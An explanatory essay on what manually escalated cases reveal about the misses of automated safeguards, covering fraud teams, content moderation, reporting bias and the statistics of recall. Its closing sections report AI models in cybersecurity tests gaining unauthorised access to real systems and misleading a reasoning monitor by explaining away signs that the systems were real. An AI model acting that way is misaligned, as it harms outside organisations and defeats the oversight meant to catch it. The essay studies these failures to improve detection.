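# What manual escalations reveal and conceal about the failures of automated safeguards

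## How cases reach human investigators

Companies that run chatbots, online shops and social networks handle far more activity than their staff could read, so they leave most of the monitoring to automated safeguards, programs that check conversations, payments or posts for signs of fraud, violence, child sexual abuse and other harm. Many of these programs are classifiers, models that learn from past examples to sort new items into categories such as "probably fraud" and "probably not". Others use simpler methods, such as a rule that holds back any large payment from an account opened the same day, or hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images. When a program marks a case as suspicious, that mark is called an automated flag.

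Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to the enforcement figures on its *System Trust and Reporting* page. Users filed 398,000 appeals in those months and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, so the company hears about some of its wrong bans from the people it banned. Appeals don't reveal misses, which are harmful cases that the automated safeguard did not flag. A user who was after something harmful has no reason to report that the safeguard let the conversation pass.

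Some misses still come to light because a customer complains, an employee notices something odd or a bank sends a notice. A manual escalation is a case that a person brings to investigators independently of any automated flag. An automated system may have flagged the same case, but the person did not rely on that flag. People in the industry also use "escalate" more loosely, to describe a reviewer passing a flagged case to a senior colleague, but that case still came through the automated route.

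### A fraud department as a model

In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe a model of the daily work of an anti-fraud department, drawing on their experience at the travel site Booking.com. If someone tries to pay for a hotel room with a stolen card, the request goes to a "decision system", which combines a machine learning model's score with rules that the fraud investigators have written. It can let the booking through, ask for further verification, block it, or send it to an investigator.

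An investigator who receives the case gathers evidence, which takes minutes to days, and decides whether the case is fraud. If it is, the investigator cancels the order or blocks the user, and may write a new rule to catch similar attempts until the model can detect them. The company also records each decision as a label and uses it the next time it trains the model.

Fraud can still surface after the decision system lets a booking through. Somebody may complain to customer service, whose staff pass the complaint to the investigators; Tax and colleagues call this an internal escalation. Or the card issuer may notify the company that the payment was fraudulent, which they call an external escalation, and which labels the booking as fraudulent without any investigation by the company's staff. These notices arrive days or weeks after the event. Investigators also look for new fraud trends on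 their own initiative, but their time is limited, and frequent false alarms from the software or customer service would soon wear them out.

Tax and colleagues point out that labels collected this way give a lopsided picture of fraud. Recent cases have no label yet. Investigators overlook some fraud because it is well hidden or because they are busy. When the system blocks a payment automatically, the company cannot confirm its suspicion, so many firms deliberately let a small share of payments through as a control group. We can add fraudulent bookings that pass the decision system and never draw a complaint, which look the same as honest ones in the company's records.

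### The routes in AI services and on social platforms

AI companies have built something similar. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the automated route for ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists scan what users write and how they behave. When a tool flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then decides whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. A small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go on to a deeper investigation with structured risk criteria. If OpenAI concludes that the danger to others is imminent and credible, it notifies the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company published that count without a baseline. More than 200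 referrals in a quarter could mean that the system finds nearly every dangerous user or only a small fraction of them.

User reports are the most familiar alternative to classifiers' flags. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years talking to six online services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. Its *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) gives a stylised account of how services handle these reports. The user typically looks through a list of policies and picks the one the post seems to break. The report, like a classifier's flag, then goes to human moderators and may have to wait. Meta, for instance, ranks cases awaiting review by how likely they are to be real violations, how fast the post is spreading and how severe the harm would be. A few services, such as the children's app Lego Life, have people check everything before publication,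 but Ofcom found this uncommon. Moderators elsewhere typically see only what a classifier has flagged or a person has reported, so they don't see harmful posts that escape both.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and external notices alongside automated detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "dual-pillar framework" of proactive detection and user reporting for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law. User reporting probably matters less for a chatbot than for a social network, where anyone who sees a public post can report it. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human reader, and if that person is planning the harm, no one else is there to report it.

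Employees are a strong source of cases in at least one field, fraud by staff against their own employer. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects such cases from its members, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the detection of 43% of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). Internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered only about a third as many, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. The collection includes only frauds that somebody detected and an ACFE member then investigated, so the 43% is a share of detected fraud and does not indicate how many frauds went unnoticed.

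How far this applies to AI companies is uncertain. A bookkeeper routinely sees a colleague's invoices, while OpenAI limits even its reviewers' access to what users write. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) does require managers to promptly pass on concerns from staff, including those about safety. Staff could also use it to report a dangerous user, but the policy is mainly about the company's own decisions and conduct.

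Outside bodies can have information that the company lacks. A card issuer hears from the cardholder, and a charity that works with abused children may recognise a coded phrase that a classifier misses. Some platforms prioritise reports from trusted organisations. Ofcom cites YouTube, which does so because it considers these reporters highly accurate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires large platforms' transparency reports to have separate entries for orders from authorities, notices from the public, notices from officially recognised "trusted flaggers", and action the platform took on its own initiative.

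In the last route, which companies want least, the police or the press make a case public and the company then searches its own records. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote that the company's automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that, after human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police before management decided against it. That discussion was not an employee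 escalation, because the automated system had already flagged the account. People later criticised a human decision about how to handle the flagged case.

The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the shooter's name. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed it. It is less clear whether the violence classifiers also missed anything, because O'Leary did not describe what the shooter had written there.

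Ordinary police requests are a much weaker signal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two legal demands for account content and 20 for other records. Such a demand may draw the company's attention to a user, but it does not necessarily mean that a safeguard failed.

### Counting what the routes bring in

In an invented example, a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. The safeguard flags 5,000 conversations, 700 of them harmful and 4,300 harmless. People escalate 240 harmful conversations, 210 of which the safeguard also flagged. The example assumes that investigators judge every case they see correctly, which real investigators do not. The 1,000 harmful conversations then fall into four groups, depending on whether the safeguard flagged them and whether people escalated them.

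| Harmful conversations | Escalated by a person | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the safeguard | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that is harmful, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. (Social platforms often count views instead of posts, so that a harmful video seen by a million people weighs more than one seen by ten.) Recall is the share of all harmful cases that the safeguard flags:

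recall = flagged harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases = 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70%

The other 30% are the 300 misses in the "not flagged" row. People brought 30 of these to investigators. The remaining 270 are unseen misses, which neither the software nor any person picked out. Recall does not measure false alarms, so one also needs precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Here it is 700 out of 5,000, or 14%.

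Precision is easy to measure because the company can read all 5,000 flagged conversations. Recall is much harder because its denominator includes the 270 harmful conversations that were neither flagged nor reported, which the company does not know about. It knows only three of the four cells (210, 490 and 30), which add up to 730 harmful conversations. Dividing the 700 harmful conversations that the safeguard flagged by these 730 gives a recall of 96%, but the true figure is 70%. The estimate is too high because of selection bias. A harmful conversation becomes known only when the safeguard flags it or a person reports it, so the known cases are mostly ones the safeguard caught and are not a fair sample of all harmful cases.

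Platforms often publish the share of removed material that automated systems detected first. Ofcom cites YouTube's statement that this share was 93.7% for videos removed in the first quarter of 2023. On Microsoft's Xbox services in late 2022, the equivalent share was 100% for phishing and 27.9% for adult sexual content. These percentages show how companies found the material they acted on. They don't measure recall, the share of all harmful material that the automated systems caught, because they exclude harmful material that nobody found. A service could reach 100% by catching a little material automatically and ignoring every user report. The European Commission requires platforms to state the recall of their automated removals and explain how they calculated it, and says they may also report the miss rate. A platform cannot calculate either number from its flags and reports alone.

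The fourth cell can't be calculated from the three known ones. The company in the example would hold exactly the same records if there were no unseen misses, which would make its recall 96%, or if there were 2,700, which would make it about 20%. Looking for the misses directly would take a lot of reading. The 270 are scattered among nearly 995,000 conversations that no one has examined, so a reviewer who opened these at random would read about 3,700 for each miss found. Outside an invented example, the number in the fourth cell is always unknown and has to be estimated.

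## Why some failures are reported and others are not

In the invented example, people escalated 30 of the safeguard's 300 misses. Those 30 are almost certainly not a random sample, so investigators can't study them and assume that the other 270 were much the same. A harmful case has to get through several steps before an investigator looks at it. Someone has to see the harm, recognise it, want it stopped, know where to report it and think a report worth the trouble. The report then has to get past triage, where the company decides which cases its staff examine and how far they pursue them.

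The chance that a miss gets all the way is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance applies only to the cases that survived the step before:

P(acted on) = P(seen) × P(recognised) × P(someone wants it stopped) × P(they know where to report) × P(they think it worthwhile) × P(passes triage)

If each of the six chances were 68%, their product would be about 10%, which matches the 30 in 300. So nine in ten misses can go unreported even if each step loses only about a third of the misses that reach it. If any one chance is zero for some kind of harm, the product is also zero, and people escalate no cases of that kind, however high the other chances are.

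### From seeing a harm to reporting it

Chatbot conversations rarely have an outside witness. With ordinary crime, the police are more likely to hear of an incident when a third party was present, according to research cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). Victims and witnesses supply around 80% of crime reports and police officers at the scene only about 6%, according to research summarised in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024).

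Some harms develop too slowly for anyone to see them at a single moment. Suppose a user becomes more and more convinced of a delusion over three months of talking to a chatbot. Friends may notice the change without ever seeing the conversations, while a reviewer who reads one conversation may find nothing alarming. OpenAI has acknowledged, as Gizmodo reported, that its model's safety performance can also degrade during longer interactions.

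People who see a harm may not recognise it. A customer who still trusts a fraudulent investment adviser sees no reason to complain. People also disagree about which posts are hateful. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) had human annotators classify a random sample of 10,000 tweets from August 2020. Within a month, Twitter had removed the tweet or suspended its author in 3.6% of the cases that most annotators considered hateful, and in only 9.1% of the cases that all of them considered hateful.

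For a failure to be reported, someone who knows about it must also want the harm stopped. When a chatbot helps a user write a phishing email, the only person who knows is the user, who got what they wanted. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT, in conversations over two months, that he planned to kill his young son and attack the police. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The boy didn't know about the conversations, so he could hardly have reported them. OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities.

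Images of child sexual abuse pose the same problem, since the people who exchange them want them and the child in the picture usually doesn't know who is viewing it. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, asked 13 online service providers which method they found most useful for detecting each of 12 kinds of abuse. User reports came first for nine of the 12, including harassment, hate speech and terrorism. For child sexual abuse imagery, automated scanning came first by a wide margin. Pfefferkorn did not ask the providers for their reasons, but the lack of a complainant would explain much of that result.

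A person who wants to complain still has to find the right place. Twelve of Pfefferkorn's 13 providers had a reporting tool inside their service. Eleven of them said users could report spam with it, eight said hate speech, and only six said terrorism, even though the providers as a group rated user reports the best way to detect terrorism. These counts may be a little low because one provider's tool did not distinguish between types of abuse. The 13 providers were also recruited largely through professional contacts and cannot represent the industry. Outside channels are much less familiar. Quint et al. (2026) cite German survey evidence that 34% of the population have reported content to a platform, while about 5% report it through independent organisations.

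Many people who know where to report a problem choose not to. On a large platform, they can expect someone else to do it. Crime victims who stayed silent used to say mainly that the matter was too trivial, but Wu and Frias-Martinez note that the most common reason is now that the police could do nothing. Others fear retaliation or have a personal relationship with the offender. Willingness to report also varies by neighbourhood, and residents of one may report a problem three times as fast as residents of another. A drop in complaints may therefore mean that users have given up. At Pinterest, the number of reports has been only weakly linked to prevalence.

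### Who reports

Companies know who their reporters are but rarely publish anything about them, so most research relies on asking people whether they have reported anything. Quint et al. instead surveyed people known to have filed a report. They worked with REspect!, a German organisation that takes reports of potentially illegal posts, passes possible crimes to the police and has official status as a trusted flagger. Everyone who filed a report between May 2024 and July 2025 saw a link to an anonymous survey. The researchers discarded 156 inauthentic responses, which most likely came from people attacking the portal at the time, leaving 699 reporters. They compared these reporters with 1,353 people from an online panel chosen to resemble the German adult population.

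Of the reporters, 54% were men, 39% were women, and 7% were in other categories or declined to say. Forty-five percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Quint et al. also describe them as older, but their average age was 47, only slightly above the population's average of 45.

The reporters differed far more clearly from the comparison group in their politics. In the previous year, 84% of the reporters had signed a petition, 81% had posted a political opinion online and half had attended a protest. They were well to the left of the comparison group and put more weight on protecting people from harm, while the general public leaned towards free expression. Only 18% had reported an attack on themselves and 2% an attack on someone they knew, while 39% had reported content aimed at a group they did not belong to. When asked why they report content in general, 35% chose civic duty and 19% chose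 advocating for a specific cause. Most had used REspect! once, and a small group of frequent users, who were politically more alike than the rest, sent a disproportionate share of the reports.

The survey probably exaggerates some of this. Between 5% and 11% of those who saw the link each month took part, and people who volunteer for an unpaid survey about civic behaviour are likely to be unusually civic-minded. The reporters also placed themselves on a political scale from "liberal" to "conservative", while everyone else used one from "left" to "right". Reporting to an outside organisation takes more effort than pressing a button under a post. Many respondents did it because they thought the platforms ignored reports, so the data exclude people who thought the same and stopped reporting altogether.

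Even with those caveats, such a group is unlikely to report a representative sample of illegal posts. Its members will tend to notice what appears in their own feeds (42% had seen the reported content on Facebook and 27% on X) and what offends their own values. More than half of the reports concerned intolerance, such as discrimination or dehumanising language. A scam that circulates among people with no interest in politics may have just as many victims but go unreported.

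### What a single report changes

This selection would matter little if a platform's algorithms found every serious violation anyway. Jiménez-Durán tested whether Twitter's did. Over two months he collected 6,000 tweets, each from a different user. Almost all contained slurs about disability, and the rest denied the Holocaust. Twitter's policy on hateful conduct covered both. He reported a random half of the tweets, each the day after it appeared, so the reported and unreported tweets were otherwise alike.

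Within three weeks, Twitter was 66% more likely to have removed a tweet from the reported half than one he left alone, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. These figures imply that it removed about 3.5% of the tweets he reported and about 2.1% of the others, or roughly 40 extra removals among 3,000 reports.

Because he chose at random which tweets to report, the reports must have caused the extra removals. If two tweets are equally abusive, the one that a reader reports is more likely to be removed. People who report content therefore help decide which rules a platform enforces in practice and on whose behalf. If they resemble the respondents in Quint et al., a politically active minority has more of this influence than everyone else.

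Reports had limited influence, though. More than 96% of the reported tweets were still up after three weeks. Some of the users who posted them will have received penalties that outsiders cannot see, such as a temporary lock. For 6.6% of the accounts he reported, Twitter told Jiménez-Durán that it had found a violation, but he could see no sanction. The experiment measured the effect of one stranger's report on a narrow set of slurs, under Twitter's previous ownership. A coordinated campaign might achieve more, and Quint et al. warn that users sometimes report posts strategically to silence opponents.

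### When some places report more than others

Unequal reporting does further damage when a company or public body uses the reports to decide where to look next. Akpinar and colleagues studied this in predictive policing, where software forecasts which parts of a city will have the most crime so that police can patrol them. Critics had mostly objected to software that learns from arrests, because arrests depend on where officers already go. Vendors replied that they use victims' reports instead, and Akpinar and colleagues asked whether that solves the problem.

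Researchers simulated a city based on Bogotá so that they would know the true amount of crime. Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. Across districts, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and between 13% and 33% of victims had reported the crime. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched the reporting rate in the survey.

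The forecasting model, which resembles a widely used commercial product, treats crimes rather like earthquakes that cause aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime λ at a location (x, y) and time t as

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

The term μ is the background rate at that location. The sum runs over all earlier crimes k, each of which raises the expected rate nearby by an amount g that fades with time and distance. An unreported crime adds nothing to the sum and also lowers the model's estimate of the background rate. Akpinar and colleagues trained one copy of the model on all crimes and another on reported crimes only. On each of 189 simulated days, each copy selected as hot spots the 50 one-square-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts. The team repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

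The copy that had learned from all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The copy that had learned from reports went badly wrong in Usaquén, the district with the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, where it predicted on average only 20.4% of the true number. In Kennedy, where victims reported more often, it predicted 126.1%. The table compares four districts. Its fourth column is the product of the two before it, and the last gives the lowest true crime rate at which the model would pick a square. (Those rates are low because the simulation used one-fortieth of the population.)

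| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Reporting victims per 100 residents | True crimes per square per day needed for a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6 | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 4.5 | 0.32 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would send a patrol there. A simpler model based on moving averages produced similar disparities.

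Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often picked the wrong squares within the district. Dividing by Usaquén's rate of 0.13 multiplies every square there by the same factor, but by chance a larger share of crimes went unreported in some squares than in others. An accurate correction would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

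The real effect could be larger or smaller. The researchers made the model's task easy by generating the crimes with the same kind of formula that it used to forecast them, and they assumed that everyone within a district reports at the same rate. Few cities have survey data this detailed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies a single reporting probability to every neighbourhood in Baltimore, so it cannot capture this effect.

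It is also unsafe to guess which groups report least. One study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found the highest reporting rate, 44%, for assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, against 25–33% for other combinations, although many people would expect low reporting in Black neighbourhoods in the United States. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, searched 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City for areas whose pattern of reports differs from that of otherwise similar areas. They recommend investigating such areas more closely and stress that the records alone can't separate low crime from low reporting. Similarly, a company that receives few complaints from speakers of a particular language can't tell from the complaints alone whether its safeguards rarely fail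 those speakers or the speakers rarely report failures.

### Triage as a second filter

The organisation that receives a report can introduce its own bias when it decides what to do with it. Wu and Frias-Martinez give an example from research in Kensington. Middle-class residents tended to report crimes, and the police tended to record them. White working-class residents also complained, but the police often rejected their reports. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report. Both the white working-class residents and the racially mixed communities would look safer in the statistics than they were, but a campaign to encourage reporting would help only the racially mixed communities. Wu and Frias-Martinez still had to combine reporting and recording into a single reporting rate, because police forces hardly ever release the data needed to separate them.

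Whether a failure is reported also depends on how many cases staff can review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the few people at OpenAI who read worrying ChatGPT conversations can't get through them all. If cases double and the number of reviewers stays the same, a case has to look worse to get the same attention, even though no one decided to raise the threshold.

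In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI detected the shooter's first account and staff reviewed it, but the company did not refer it to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives the same outline as the letter from O'Leary. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* adds that the company had considered a referral and concluded that the activity did not meet the "higher threshold" for one. OpenAI thus had one threshold for a ban and a higher one for telling the police, and this account met only the first. Such cases end in a ban that nobody outside the company hears about, and the user can open a new account, as the shooter did.

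Who decided against a referral is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, concern for the company's image affected a decision that was supposed to depend on the danger.

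Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account under the new criteria. The work with experts began "several months ago", she wrote, so at least part of this change seems to have begun before the shooting. Her new promises included direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic reviews of the thresholds that the automated systems use to detect violence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the failure to alert the police, DW reported.

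The Next Web (2026) pointed out that these changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time. Outsiders also can't tell how much difference the changes have made, because there is no earlier quarter to compare with the 200-odd police referrals of the third quarter of 2026. Rijo noted that the company has promised its first regular safety report for early 2027 but has not committed to particular statistics.

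The number of reports a company makes depends partly on the threshold for reporting. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children from January to June 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of police referrals over violence. American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they become aware of, while OpenAI sets its own threshold for threats of violence. The ratio is therefore very little evidence of whether such material or threats of violence are more common among its users.

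### Do people report what matters most?

A company might reply that this selection is useful. People are more likely to complain when something serious has happened, and they may notice a new kind of scam that a classifier trained on old ones would miss. Escalated cases would then overrepresent the worst and newest failures.

Crime surveys support part of this. In 2018, Americans reported 61% of aggravated assaults to the police but only 38% of simple assaults, according to government figures that Akpinar and colleagues quote. Victims are more likely to report a crime if the offender had a weapon or injured them. Police records of assault therefore over-represent serious cases.

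The tendency for more serious harms to be reported more often does not hold across different types of crime. Victims report 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. In a town with 100 of each, police records would make robbery look two and a half times as common. Severity makes a harm easier to recognise and gives people a stronger reason to report it. But it has much less effect when the victim is afraid of the offender, and none when there is no one to complain, which is why companies find some of the most serious material online mainly through automated scanning.

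Evidence on novelty is weaker. Pfefferkorn's providers rated user reports highest for several kinds of abuse whose form keeps changing, such as misinformation and phishing. But among the nine providers that also scan content automatically, scanning was rated higher for phishing, and Pfefferkorn did not ask about new and old tactics separately. If a new scam is also new to its victims, they are slow to realise that they have anything to report.

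A company has some reason to think that the stalking complaints it receives include many of the worst cases, but a lack of complaints about child grooming gives it no reason to think that grooming is rare.

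## What an escalated case can and cannot establish

Suppose a woman complains that someone used a chatbot to write threatening messages to her. Investigators find the conversation, agree that it was harmful and see that the safeguard never flagged it. This one confirmed miss proves that the safeguard has a gap, however unusual the way the company learned of it, because even a badly skewed selection of cases is made up of conversations that took place.

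The case can also show why the safeguard failed. Investigators can rerun the conversation through the classifier and check its score. If the score falls just short of the threshold, the threshold may be too high. A very low score suggests that the classifier never learned to recognise this sort of threat. Sometimes the case shows that the failure happened at another stage. For example, a better classifier would not have changed OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, because staff had already reviewed the account.

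Once investigators understand the cause, they can search old records for other conversations with the same features, but they still don't have a failure rate. In the invented chatbot example, a company that counted only the 30 escalated misses would understate how often its safeguard fails by a factor of ten. If it somehow knew that people escalate one miss in ten, it could divide 30 by 0.1 to get the total of 300. Even with that knowledge, a single escalated miss would be compatible with anything from one miss to about fifty.

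### "Our safeguard caught nearly everything people reported"

A company under criticism might check its escalated cases against its safeguard's flags and announce that the safeguard had already caught nearly all of them. That result measures recall only among the cases that people escalated.

Let r be the recall, a the chance that a person escalates a harmful case that the safeguard flagged, and b the chance that a person escalates a harmful case that it missed. Out of all harmful cases, a fraction ra is then both flagged and escalated, and a fraction (1 − r)b is missed and escalated. So

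flagged share of escalations = ra ÷ (ra + (1 − r)b)

In the running example, r is 0.7, a is 0.3 (210 of 700) and b is 0.1 (30 of 300). The share is 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.03), or 87.5%, although the safeguard catches only 70% of harmful conversations.

The share equals recall only when a and b are equal, and it is higher than recall whenever a is greater than b. There is good reason to expect a to be greater than b on many services. An explicit threat alarms readers and gets a high score from a classifier, while readers and classifiers may both miss a coded one. A flagged post that stays visible while it waits for review can also keep receiving reports.

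The company can measure a because it has a list of all 700 flagged harmful conversations and can count how many of them people also escalated. It can't measure b the same way without a list of the misses. In the table, the company's records stay fixed (700 flagged harmful conversations, 210 of them escalated, plus 30 escalated misses) and only b varies.

| Chance that someone escalates a miss (b) | Misses implied by the 30 escalated ones | Recall | Flagged share of escalations |
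|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 300 | 70% | 87.5% |
| 3% | 1,000 | 41% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 19% | 87.5% |

The announcement would be equally true in every row.

The gap can appear even if people ignore whatever the classifier responds to. Suppose the 1,000 harmful conversations consist of 500 about stalking and 500 about fraud. The safeguard flags 90% of the stalking and 50% of the fraud, again 700 in total. People escalate 40% of the stalking and 2% of the fraud, whether or not the safeguard flagged it. Investigators then receive 200 stalking cases, 180 of them already flagged, and 10 fraud cases, 5 of them already flagged, so 185 of the 210 cases, or 88%, were already flagged. Within each kind of harm, a and b are equal, but people mostly report the kind that the safeguard is good at catching.

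The bias can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. Some safeguards block a message before anyone receives it, so few people can complain about the flagged cases. If a falls to 0.02 while r stays at 0.7 and b at 0.1, people escalate 14 flagged cases and 30 misses. Flagged cases are then 14 of the 44 escalated cases, or about 32%. A journalist who collected users' complaints could correctly write that the safeguard had missed about two-thirds of the cases in them, although its recall is still 70%.

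So the figure can't rank two companies if one blocks messages at once and the other flags them for later review. It is also unreliable over time. Suppose users of the original service lose faith in its complaints form, which only those with an unflagged case needed, and b drops from 0.1 to 0.05. The flagged share rises from 87.5% to 93%, even though the safeguard has not improved and the company now learns of half as many of its failures.

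### When silence is evidence

The extreme case is a company that receives no escalations at all about some kind of harm. How much this should reassure it depends on b. If there were N misses and each had the same independent chance b of being escalated, then

P(no escalations) = (1 − b)^N

A manager who has received no escalations may still worry that the safeguard missed 100 cases. If people escalate one miss in ten, the chance of hearing about none of the 100 is about 1 in 38,000, so the manager can stop worrying about that many. If people escalate one in a thousand, the chance is 90%. With no misses it would be 100%, so receiving no escalations barely helps to distinguish 100 misses from none.

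The formula can be rearranged to give the largest number of misses that is plausible when no cases have been escalated. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is roughly 3 ÷ b, or about 30 misses when b is 10% and about 3,000 when b is 0.1%. When b is zero, there is no upper limit.

In practice, silence is weaker evidence than this, for two reasons. First, reports are not independent, since a broken form or a language the support staff can't read will suppress many at once. Second, the company usually has to guess b. To estimate it, the company must find misses another way, such as by randomly sampling unflagged traffic, and then count the ones people had already reported.

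### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

One such silence occurred at Anthropic in 2026. The company regularly uses exercises in a simulated network to test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks. It runs these tests without the safeguards of its public products, to measure what the underlying model can do. In several exercises, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

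On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

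The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic identified all three within a day of starting to look and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything. In one incident, a public software registry's security system had automatically removed something the model had uploaded, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built the tests learned of the problem from the removal. Strictly speaking, these were not manual escalations, because nobody brought Anthropic the cases. It started looking because of another company's account of a similar failure.

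Anthropic's first search was incomplete. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, which are full records of what a model wrote and did in each run, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which predated the other three and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

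Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as it explained in September. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second pass. People reading them at five minutes each would have needed nearly 400 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

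A search of this kind finds a case only if the case is in the collection, passes the first filter and gets the right verdict at the end, so

recall of the search = share in the collection × share passing the filter × share judged correctly

If each share were 90%, the search would still miss 27% of the cases. Anthropic's July search failed at the first step, so it would have missed the January incident even if an agent had correctly judged every transcript it was given.

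The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but limited evidence about the last two steps. Even if the four had been a random sample of all such incidents, a search with a recall of 47% would find all four about one time in twenty. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic's earlier searches had already found them. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it could not be expected to find a model causing harm in some other way. The transcripts Anthropic lists come mainly from testing and training, so the result is much stronger evidence about those settings than about customers' use.

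### Moving from a case to a cause or a rate

The misconfiguration was easier to establish than why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of the changes the company made, including more thorough monitoring. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend). The models had written that they thought the systems were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that explanation.

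By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Staff had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It searched the training process for the origin of the biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause.

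Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three. A new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning misled it into treating the setting as a simulation. A single case can thus reveal a specific weakness that engineers might not have thought to test. Success on the same cases is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, particularly for monitors that Anthropic designed after it knew about the incidents.

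Anthropic also built a simulated replica of one exercise and ran several models through it. The model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Each rate is based on a known number of trials, but the trials took place in the replica, and Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to real systems.

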